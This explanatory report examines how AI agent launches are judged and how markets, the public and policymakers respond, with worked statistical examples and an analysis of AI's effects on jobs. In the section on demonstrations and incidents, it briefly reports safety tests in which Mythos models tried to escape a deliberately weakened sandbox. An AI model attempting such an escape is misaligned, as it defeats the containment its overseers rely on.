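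Vo (2026), one of a few people with early access to GPT-6 Astra, describes in *GPT-6 Astra Review* how she tried it on a list of tasks that every model she had tested over six months had got stuck on. She also used it to automate complex work with customer records. Fixing the list beforehand kept her from choosing tasks that suited Astra. But a list of past failures favours any new model, because some of the failures were bad luck and even a model no better than the earlier ones would succeed on a few. OpenAI also decides who gets early access.

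Astra's main computer-use score held up when Aggarwal and colleagues tested it later, although they used the benchmark's tasks rather than their own. Steel.dev describes reproductions that don't involve the benchmark's authors as "still rare", and on 5 December Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard still did not list Astra.

### Two launches from 2025

These cases are history and say little about today's agents, but they show how quickly outsiders can correct a first impression.

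Manus, an agent from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, appeared in early March 2025. Its launch video showed it screening CVs, researching property and analysing shares. Most people needed an invitation to try it, so far more people saw the video than used the agent. Within days, a TechCrunch reporter who had access asked Manus to order a sandwich. It crashed on the first attempt, and on the second it found a suitable sandwich but couldn't complete the order.

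OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 with examples such as buying the ingredients for a breakfast and making a slide deck. Several groups of paying customers could use it from the first day, which let far more people test it. Five days later, Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, judged it a big improvement but still not reliable enough for important tasks. Landymore, in *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, also reported that it recommended a baseball stadium in the middle of the ocean. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks*, a reporter gave it five everyday jobs over a week and found some results impressive and others frustrating.

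Usage figures took much longer to come out. About six months after the launch, The Information reported that ChatGPT agent had peaked at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, and fallen below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped to reach 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users, or 68 million people. A person familiar with the project said that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that speed, reliability and security problems also hurt the agent.

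The correction was faster for Astra because the main facts were public from the start. ARC Prize published both harness results on launch day, Willison included both in his launch note, and Fortune clarified its story the next day.

### Which later signs count most?

The best evidence of ability is an independent test on tasks the developer hasn't seen. The first results can arrive on launch day if the test's owner has early access, as ARC Prize did. Results from a new set of long office tasks take weeks or months, because someone has to write the tasks, build the checks and pay for the runs.

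Repeat use is better evidence than early totals that an agent is broadly usable, because people who come back have usually decided that it saves them time. Repeat use takes two or three months to appear. Early totals mostly measure curiosity, and use of ChatGPT agent was highest around its launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after GPT-5.6 came out. The share of those users who were still giving the agents tasks in October would be more useful.

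Paid use is strong evidence when customers pay specifically for the agent. This evidence can come from monthly subscribers at their second or third renewal, but may take more than a year to come from a company on a yearly contract. Astra is included in existing ChatGPT subscriptions, so subscription revenue doesn't measure how much people value its computer use. Purchases of extra credits would be more informative. With ChatGPT agent, the company had financial evidence before outsiders did. OpenAI had halved its 2025 forecast for revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion, before the public learned that use had collapsed.

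### How far should a sceptic move?

Bayes' rule calculates this by multiplying the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company claims that its agent finishes 80% of office tasks on the first attempt. A sceptic thinks the true figure is 50% and gives the company's claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The company then allows itself up to five attempts to record a flawless clip, and releases one.

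An agent with an 80% success rate would almost certainly produce at least one good clip in five attempts (1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%), but so would an agent with a 50% success rate (1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%). The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the sceptic should raise the probability that the agent has the higher success rate from 10% to 10.3%.

Now suppose an outsider picks ten new tasks and allows one attempt at each, and the agent finishes eight. The likelihood ratio is (0.8⁸ × 0.2²)/0.5¹⁰, or about 6.9. The table shows how far each result, on its own, should move the sceptic from an initial probability of 10%.

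| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best clip from five attempts | 1.03 | 10.3% |
| One success on an outsider's task, first attempt | 1.6 | 15% |
| 8 of 10 new tasks finished | 6.9 | 43% |
| 16 of 20 new tasks finished | 47 | 84% |
| 5 of 10 new tasks finished | 0.11 | 1.2% |

The clip is much stronger evidence when the doubt is more extreme. Suppose a second sceptic thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeds at this kind of task 50% of the time or 5% of the time. The weaker agent would have a 23% chance of producing at least one good clip in five attempts, so the clip should raise this sceptic's confidence in the better agent from 50% to 81%. A selected demonstration can show that an agent is able to do a task at all, even when it reveals almost nothing about how often the agent succeeds.

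The replication figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If all twenty were bookings on the same website, one feature of that site that happened to suit the agent could explain most of the successes, and the sceptic's view should change much less than the table shows. Ten varied tasks, such as expense claims and calendar changes, could be stronger evidence than a hundred similar ones.

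## How do the public, investors and policymakers respond to sudden demonstrations?

Striking AI launches have moved share prices within days and drawn heavy news coverage within weeks, but so far they have done little to make AI a priority for voters. The reaction depends only loosely on the size of the advance. For example, one of the sharpest falls in software shares followed an update that Anthropic had presented as fairly minor.

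### Three theories of attention

The main theories come from cases such as pollution, crime and oil spills. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages. First, a problem exists but few people notice it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Third, people realise what a solution would cost. Fourth, their interest gradually declines. Fifth, the issue settles at a lower level of attention. For a striking AI demonstration, the cycle predicts a burst of excitement and worry that fades even if the technology keeps improving.

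Downs relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood tested his idea on US government records. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Activity then fell but stayed above its earlier level. In five policy areas, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

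Individual areas varied widely around that average. Activity in welfare more than doubled, while transport went from about 17% of its total per decade to 19%. The last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years. Public attention sometimes leads to new agencies and programmes that outlast it.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe that most policies barely change from year to year. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that small groups of specialists handle most issues out of public view and adjust policy in small steps. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they and their colleagues argue that a widely accepted image of an issue protects this arrangement. For example, people once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents got them to think of danger instead, the specialists began to lose control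 of nuclear policy.

Once an issue gets attention beyond specialists, that attention attracts more. In the late 1960s, US press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it as the country's top problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The trigger can be small if pressure has been building for a long time. On this theory, most AI demonstrations will lead to no policy change, but an occasional one will lead to a change far out of proportion to the event. A single case can't refute this, so a fair test has to look at many launches.

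In Thomas Birkland's theory, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

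*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) used natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples, and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Changing the law is harder. School shootings, for example, get a great deal of attention but don't often lead to new policy, because rival groups promote their own accounts of the problem. A single event is also less likely to produce action than a run of similar ones.

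An AI launch meets only part of Birkland's definition. It is sudden, and everyone hears about it at once, but major launches are no longer rare and usually hurt nobody. A launch might still reveal possible harm to a particular group, such as insurance claims processors or a software company's shareholders.

| Theory | After a striking demonstration | After a harmful incident |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention jumps, then fades, perhaps to a higher level than before | The same, with alarm outweighing enthusiasm |
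| Punctuated equilibrium | Usually no policy change, occasionally a very large one | The same, but the incident is more likely to change how people see AI |
| Focusing events | Little, unless it reveals harm to an identifiable group | A good chance of reaching the political agenda, and a smaller chance of a new law |

### How the news covered ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, is the best-studied case. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which tracks online news worldwide, found that mentions of ChatGPT rose sharply from 4 December, levelled off for a month, then climbed again from 4 January, almost in a straight line. Online searches followed nearly the same path. Estimates of public interest based on the first month would therefore have been far too low.

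For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The paper's detailed figures show a rise from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, just over sixfold, although its abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention.

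Even sixfold may be a little high, because the researchers found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which could reflect a lack of interest or a gap in the search results. But BuzzFeed, which had covered AI more before the launch, published about three times as much afterwards, so coverage clearly rose.

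The launch also drew attention to AI in general. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so very roughly 200–400 articles a month covered AI without mentioning ChatGPT, still well above the earlier total of 132.

Worried language also became more common in the coverage. The share of articles with language about danger, crime, weapons or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Part of the rise in the share could be because the average article mentioned AI a third more times. But such language also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the themes that the software identified in sentences about AI.

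Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained such language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from afterwards. Many of the new worries were specific, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

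### What the public made of it

More alarming coverage doesn't necessarily alarm readers. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) compared four surveys of a panel of Dutch adults in 2023 with 2,056 articles from the Dutch press.

| | Jan/Feb | Mar/Apr | Jul/Aug | Sep/Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected size of its effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
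| Expected direction of its effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

More than half the panel had heard of ChatGPT within about two months of its launch, and nearly nine in ten had within a year. Awareness in the whole population probably rose somewhat more slowly, because asking people about ChatGPT makes them aware of it and online panels may attract people who like technology. The researchers also removed anyone who said they knew of ChatGPT and later said they didn't, and the panel shrank from 1,212 people to 750.

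Dubèl and colleagues looked for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly hostile debate about a supposed threat, and didn't find one. Respondents were mildly pessimistic at the start, slightly more so in spring, and back to their initial level by autumn. The proportion of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the Dutch press fell during the year.

News coverage taught people that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But people who saw more negative coverage didn't become significantly more negative. The researchers didn't know which articles people had read and estimated exposure from their usual reading habits, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

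These results are more consistent with Ryazanov and colleagues' than they seem. The Dutch study began after the launch, when coverage may already have shifted towards danger, and it measured the tone of sentences about ChatGPT rather than how often articles discussed risks. Dubèl and colleagues also accept that a panic could come later, perhaps once more children use chatbots, because earlier panics about technology were often about young people.

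The finding may not apply to computer-using agents. Anyone curious about ChatGPT could open a web page and form an opinion within minutes. These agents have usually reached business customers or subscribers first, so for a while most people know them only from launch videos and headlines.

### The Claude Cowork sell-off

Investors reacted much faster and far more strongly to Claude Cowork in early 2026. The companies hit hardest sell software by subscription over the web, known as software as a service (SaaS). The table combines four accounts: Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026); Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026); Nolan's *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026); and *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

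| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic released | What happened to share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Claude Cowork | By 18 January, SaaS shares were down 15% for the year, and Intuit had had its worst week since 2022 |
| 30 January | 11 free plugins for office work, including law, finance, sales and marketing | On 3 February, the S&P Software & Services Index fell 4%, JPMorgan's software index 7%, Thomson Reuters 16% and LegalZoom nearly 20% |
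| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, a model that can coordinate teams of agents | FactSet fell 10%, and S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq also fell sharply |
| 20 February | Claude Code Security, which finds and repairs software flaws | Shares in security software companies fell |
| 24 February | Links between Cowork and products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign, FactSet and others | SaaS shares jumped, but stayed below their earlier level |

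A strategist at the investment firm Jefferies called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse". Most of the companies that Zahn lists regained part of their losses on 4 February, though all were still below where they had started the week. By 23 February the S&P software index had fallen 25% since Cowork's launch.

Press estimates of the losses range from about $285 billion to $1 trillion, largely because they measure different things. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives the lower figure for the index's fall on a single day, 3 February. Nolan's $1 trillion figure appears only in a headline, with no dates or list of companies. The two are compatible, because a count that started in January or included more companies could have reached $1 trillion by early February. If a 4% fall was worth $285 billion, the index was worth about $7.1 trillion before that day's fall, and a 25% fall from its January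 level would come to at least $1.8 trillion.

Investors had two fears. One was that customers would use AI coding tools to build their own versions of software they had been paying for. In December, Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes such a tool, wrote that his company had replaced a paid content-management system with one it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars in recurring fees. The vendor replied that its product did things the replacement couldn't easily do, such as helping people work together. The other fear was that agents would replace the people who use the software. Many customers stay with a product because their staff know where everything is, and that would no longer be a reason to stay if agents used it instead.

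Neither fear depended on Cowork operating software through the screen, because it couldn't control the mouse and keyboard until 23 March, a month after the big falls. The plugins gave Claude ready-made ways to do particular office jobs. The episode is therefore good evidence of how investors react to a product that threatens office software, but weaker evidence of how they would react to an advance in computer use.

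Factors other than Cowork may also have contributed. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said investors had spent months moving away from the idea that every technology company would gain from AI, and had begun sorting the winners from the losers. In October he had warned that picking long-term winners this early was "close to pure guesswork", and he expected prices to swing as moods changed. The 15% fall that Semafor reported covers the whole year up to 18 January, so some of it may have come before the launch. On 5 February, the day Opus 4.6 came out, OpenAI released a new coding model that it said could also help with documents and presentations.

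Many analysts thought the reaction was overdone. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush pointed out that large companies have built their working methods around existing products and can't replace those products quickly. The research firm Gartner called predictions of the death of SaaS "premature". *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* argues that AI threatens some software companies, but that those with proprietary data, regulatory expertise or large networks of users are safer. Thomson Reuters, FactSet and LexisNexis's owner RELX are all known for their data, yet their shares all had double-digit falls. By that argument, investors sold these three companies' shares too heavily, or at least failed to distinguish them from more vulnerable companies.

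The rebound only partly supports this. Anthropic's new plugins on 24 February connected to the software companies' products instead of bypassing them, which removed one reason to expect customers to leave. But a company with five agents and one employee might still need fewer subscriptions.

### Separating a launch from the rest of the market

The press reports mostly give raw falls, which include whatever the whole market was doing that day. Economists use an event study to remove that part. They first take a period before the event and estimate how a share usually moves with the market:

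R = α + βM + error

A share's abnormal return on the day of the event is its actual return minus its predicted return, R − (α + βM). Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, α is the share's usual daily drift, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and that the market falls 1% on the day. The model predicts that software shares will fall 1.2%. If a software index falls 4%, its abnormal return is −2.8%, and the market accounts for almost a third of the fall. If a single company's shares have the same α and β but fall 16%, their abnormal return is −14.8%, and the market accounts for less than a tenth of the fall.

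The next step is to check how unusual the abnormal return is. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook, suggests counting how many trading days over the previous nine years had moves at least as large. Over a longer window, a fall must be larger to be unusual, because random daily movements add up. If the index's abnormal return is typically 1.5 points a day in either direction, the total over the 28 trading days between 12 January and 23 February would typically be about 8 points (1.5 × √28).

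The result for Cowork depends heavily on the choice of window. The plugins came out on a Friday and the biggest reported falls came the following Tuesday, so a window of one trading day would miss them. A six-week window would include them, but also the other launches and any unrelated news. The textbook's example, the effect of European stress tests on Deutsche Bank in 2016, has the same problem. The first trading day after the results was 1 August, and news that the bank had been dropped from a leading share index came on 2 August.

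Shares may also have been falling already. *Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) applies the method to the cryptocurrency ZEC after a flaw was found in its software. Its cumulative abnormal return was −16.2% in the 24 hours after it became clear that nobody could rule out past theft. But the figure for the period before the news was already −13.4%, and the paper does not treat the result as proof that the news caused the fall. The same caution applies to software shares, which had been weak for weeks before the plugins.

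Event studies also rely on the rest of the market being a fair comparison. Microsoft and Oracle are in the S&P software index and also make up a noticeable part of the wider US market, so subtracting the market's fall removes some of the effect being measured. Comparing software companies with firms that AI agents don't threaten would be better. Software shares also tend to fall together, so fifty companies don't provide fifty separate pieces of evidence.

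The best evidence that the launches mattered is that shares fell in the field each product targeted. After Anthropic released a legal plugin, LegalZoom and Thomson Reuters fell four to five times as far as the software index. Financial data providers fell after the company promoted a model for financial analysis, and security companies fell after the launch of the security tool. A general loss of faith in technology shares wouldn't produce that pattern. Reporters pick out the biggest losers and then look for an explanation, so the match may be weaker than it appears, but this probably doesn't account for all of it.

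None of this shows that investors were right. An event study measures how much a launch changed their expectations. Anthropic's plugins had been out for only two trading days when the largest losses came, so hardly any customers could have cancelled a subscription by then.

### Does attention become lasting concern?

Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey about 2025 was that 2% would name computers or advancing technology by the end of that year. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% in late 2024. In a survey of 1,000 people, that rise is about two people, so it could be chance.

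A few forecasters had predicted more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market and make people more worried about safety. Others probably chose a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought, as Epoch AI suggests. The year's launches, including ChatGPT agent, had little visible effect on this measure.

The question sets a very high bar, though, because each person has to put AI ahead of prices, healthcare and war. Questions about AI's effect on people's own lives give much higher figures. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The rise is large, but the question covers all technology and can't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of layoffs or news about them. Gallup published the figure on 15 September,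 twelve days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, so it reflects at most the first reactions to that model.

Polls suggest that September's advances in computer use had not brought AI close to the top of voters' concerns by the midterm elections on 3 November, two months after Astra's release. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a separate AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These polls don't show whether the 0.6% in the forecasting survey has risen, because they asked different questions.

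EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed having an AI data centre in their community. People can strongly oppose a local data centre and still rank AI low among national problems. Those who live near a data centre know that it affects them, so it is much closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than a video of an agent filling in a tax return is. Their opposition may also have little to do with what AI can do, since people often object to large buildings for other reasons.

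Timing can also mislead, because public opinion may shift in the same month as a model release for unrelated reasons. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) reports a fall in Gallup's measure of Americans' satisfaction with the direction of the country in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. But the fall came mainly among Republicans after the midterms, which points to the election.

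The polls fit only part of Downs's cycle. ChatGPT quickly drew public attention to AI, but the alarm expected to follow was mild, at least among the Dutch. It's too early to tell whether concern will fade, because workers' fears for their jobs are still rising.

### Does public attention reach policymakers?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied whether members of Congress follow the public's lead on AI. He collected tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, 4.9 million from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress, or about 41 a month. He tested whether a rise in one group's tweets predicted a later rise in the other's.

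When the public talked more about AI, Congress talked more about it afterwards. This was the strongest link among the public, Congress and the news media. It held for AI in general and for its economic promise, but not for its ethical and social risks, even though many people argue that the public should have a special say on those.

One possible reason is that the public said little about ethics. By Schiff's counts, about 5% of the public's messages raised ethical or social issues, compared with 28% of those from Congress, so politicians may not have needed the public to prompt them.

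Schiff does not claim that the public caused Congress to pay attention. A launch could prompt ordinary users to post within hours and politicians within days, so the public would seem to lead even if no politician had read their posts. He also cites a study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public doesn't set priorities for Congress. His data end three years before ChatGPT, when AI was a much more specialised subject.

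After a striking demonstration, speeches and hearings should come first and legislation last, if at all. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* includes a study that compared the public's priorities with what US institutions did about them. Institutions' actions matched those priorities more closely where it was easy to act and less closely where many people had to agree. In the 1960s, hearings, press coverage and public concern about crime rose together before spending did. Press coverage of AI has risen sharply, but the share of Americans calling technology the top problem was still below 1% at the end of 2025. If the crime case is a guide, conditions weren't yet right for public concern to drive a burst of legislation.

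Governments can also act without waiting for the public. In 2026 the US government had Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, says Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models have a history of being "pulled due to government directives". The two share an underlying model, but Mythos lacks Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Newer versions of both are now available, Fable 5.2 to all eligible users and Mythos 5.2 only to authorised organisations.

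The suspension was a far stronger step than a hearing, and it didn't require a majority in Congress. It shows how quickly policy can change when few people have to agree. But Gangwar doesn't give the government's reasons, so the suspension is weak evidence of how governments react to demonstrations. Officials could have been responding to what the models could do, to a particular incident, or to something else.

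### Demonstrations and incidents

Birkland's theory implies that a demonstration of what an AI system can do should have a different effect from an incident in which a system does damage. People often confuse the two because both produce headlines about how powerful AI has become. If an agent empties someone's bank account, that person and everyone else with an account at the same bank have a reason to demand action. Someone who has watched an agent book a hotel room may be impressed or uneasy, but has nothing to ask a politician to fix.

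A published safety test result could move policy more than a much more impressive product launch. Gangwar reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely) in about 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Nobody is harmed in such a test, but the result reveals a possible harm, which is enough to meet Birkland's definition if policymakers and the public hear about it at the same time.

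The Cowork sell-off, a response to a demonstration, fits this account surprisingly well. The launch revealed a possible harm to an identifiable group, shareholders. Everyone learned of it at once, and shareholders could respond immediately by selling. Most voters had no comparable stake and no equally simple way to respond.

If a government restricts one agent after an accident but leaves equally capable rivals alone, it is probably reacting to the accident rather than to the agent's ability. If it restricts all agents above a certain level of ability, it is more likely reacting to the ability. Its official reasons are also useful evidence, though it may have wanted to act for months and used an incident as its opportunity.

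With enough examples, researchers can estimate the effects separately. DeLeo and colleagues did something similar for disease. For every quarter from 1995 to 2020, they counted mentions of outbreaks in *The New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of what members of Congress say there. They estimated how much each count rose with the number of cases of Ebola, SARS, influenza and COVID-19. The same method would work for AI, with launches and incidents as separate causes, but it would need periods shorter than a quarter because several major launches can now fall within one.

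Their results also suggest that AI could come to dominate politics without any single dramatic event. COVID-19 strongly affected what Congress and the press discussed, yet it doesn't meet the definition of a focusing event, because it wasn't confined to one place and experts had expected something like it. People usually learn of slow problems through indicators, such as case numbers, which can command attention much as a disaster does when they rise fast enough. Benchmark scores are unlikely to have that effect on the public, but a steady rise in the number of people who say an agent has taken over their work might.

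## How can an effect on jobs be separated from ordinary economic fluctuation?

Suppose unemployment among office workers rises in the year after agents learn to handle expense claims reliably. To find how much of the rise agents caused, an economist would need to know what these workers' unemployment rate would have been that year without agents. Nobody can observe this counterfactual rate, so economists estimate it from other workers, other firms or other periods.

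The effect of a large enough shock on jobs is easy to estimate. When COVID-19 arrived, unemployment jumped within weeks, and the cause was clear without sophisticated statistics. Anthropic expects AI's effects to look more like those of the internet or of trade with China, which built up over years while much else was changing. Gradual effects like these are harder to isolate, and economists still disagree about how many jobs trade with China eliminated.

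### What else was happening when ChatGPT came out

Many studies treat ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the moment AI arrived, but several other things hit office jobs in the same year. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list four:

- The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, in the steepest series of rises for four decades.
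- Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and fell sharply.
- A change to Section 174 of the US tax code took effect. Companies now had to spread the deduction for domestic research spending, including developers' pay, over five years. A firm with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' pay had previously made no taxable profit, but now owed tax on a profit it hadn't made.
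- Employers were reorganising work around remote and hybrid arrangements.

Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how many jobs the tax change cost, so nobody can simply subtract it.

These are confounders because they fell hardest on jobs that AI might also affect. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found in *Looking for the Ladder* that information, finance and professional services employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing.

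How much interest rates could explain depends on how sensitivity to them is measured. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used estimates for occupations instead of industries and found that jobs more exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Their estimates cover broad occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones, so they weaken the interest-rate explanation without ruling it out.

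Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, using data on unemployment claims. AI exposure appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but this almost disappears once their analysis allows interest rates to affect exposed jobs differently from other jobs. However, there is only one national interest rate, and it rose steeply only once in the period. Anything else that hit exposed jobs at about the same time, including AI, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of interest rates.

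### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Based on the monthly totals in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 3% to 28%. A change in what AI can do almost certainly can't cause a swing that large in one month, though a few large announcements can.

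Companies that say they are cutting jobs "because of AI" can also mean several things. Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 jobs would help pay for its investment in AI, which isn't the same as AI doing the work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that companies often say they expect AI to cover the work, not that it already does. An announcement may also cover years of cuts. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30%, announced in November, runs until 2030.

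Companies have a motive to cite AI when they cut jobs, because it sounds better to investors than poor results or too much hiring. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a republished Financial Times article, found that fewer than half of such announcements in the previous year lifted the share price the next day, and that companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the following 30 trading days. Executives may still expect the explanation to impress investors.

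Announcements can also miss real effects, because a company that uses agents to avoid replacing people who leave has no cuts to announce. The count also doesn't show how many of the cuts would have happened without AI. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, 160% more than a year earlier, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. AI may have replaced more people, or companies may have started blaming it for cuts they would have made anyway.

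### Who counts as exposed

Most studies compare workers whose jobs AI could do with workers whose jobs it couldn't. This requires an exposure score for each occupation. One widely used score, by Eloundou and colleagues, gives each task in a job 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's alternative, observed exposure, counts a task only if a model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated tasks get full weight, and tasks on which Claude only assists get half.

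The two methods can give very different scores for the same job. Suppose a clerk spends half her time writing letters, 30% entering records in an old web portal and 20% meeting customers. A model can speed up the letters by itself but needs extra software for the portal, so her theoretical exposure is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%. If people use Claude to help with such letters but hardly ever for the portal, her observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. In real data on computing and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Anthropic's measure covered 33%.

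Theoretical exposure scores are informed guesses. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* warns that scores assigned by a language model vary a lot depending on which model is used. Theoretical scores also don't measure whether anyone uses AI for a task. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

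Observed use reflects one company's customers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* notes that programming dominates Claude's use, partly because Claude is known for it. A job done mainly with another company's agent could therefore look safe from AI. Observed exposure also isn't a fully independent check, because it uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks can count, as Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

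*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses an index of occupations' exposure to AI that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. Because the index predates ChatGPT, nobody could have adjusted it to fit what happened to jobs afterwards. But it is based on AI as it was then, and the technology has since changed a great deal.

Neither kind of score shows whether exposure will reduce employment. Faster work can lower prices and raise demand, and a worker who hands over the dull half of a job may become more valuable. It's also unclear how much exposure it takes to eliminate a job. If the same person has to do every task in a job, automating 80% of it may not remove the position.

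### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

The standard way to use these scores is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs over the same period. The figures below are invented.

| | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in exposed jobs | 3.0% | 4.2% | +1.2 |
| Unemployment in other jobs | 4.0% | 4.7% | +0.7 |
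| Difference between the changes | | | +0.5 |
| The same difference in an earlier downturn of similar size | | | +0.3 |
| Remainder | | | +0.2 |

If unemployment rose by 1.2 points in exposed jobs and 0.7 points in other jobs, the comparison suggests that 0.7 points of the rise in exposed jobs would have happened without AI, which leaves 0.5. But if unemployment in exposed jobs also rose by 0.3 points more than elsewhere in a downturn before modern AI, only 0.2 points could be due to AI or anything else new.

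With many occupations and months, economists usually get the 0.5 from a regression:

U(o,t) = a(o) + m(t) + δ × exposed(o) × after(t) + e(o,t)

- U(o,t) is the unemployment rate in occupation o in month t.
- a(o) is a constant for each occupation, which removes permanent differences between occupations.
- m(t) is a constant for each month, which removes anything that moves all occupations by the same amount.
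- exposed(o) is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest.
- after(t) is 1 from the date when AI is assumed to have arrived, and 0 before it.
- δ is the estimated effect, 0.5 points in the example.
- e(o,t) is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The estimate is right only if, without AI, unemployment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount after the chosen date. This parallel-trends assumption allows the groups to start at different levels.

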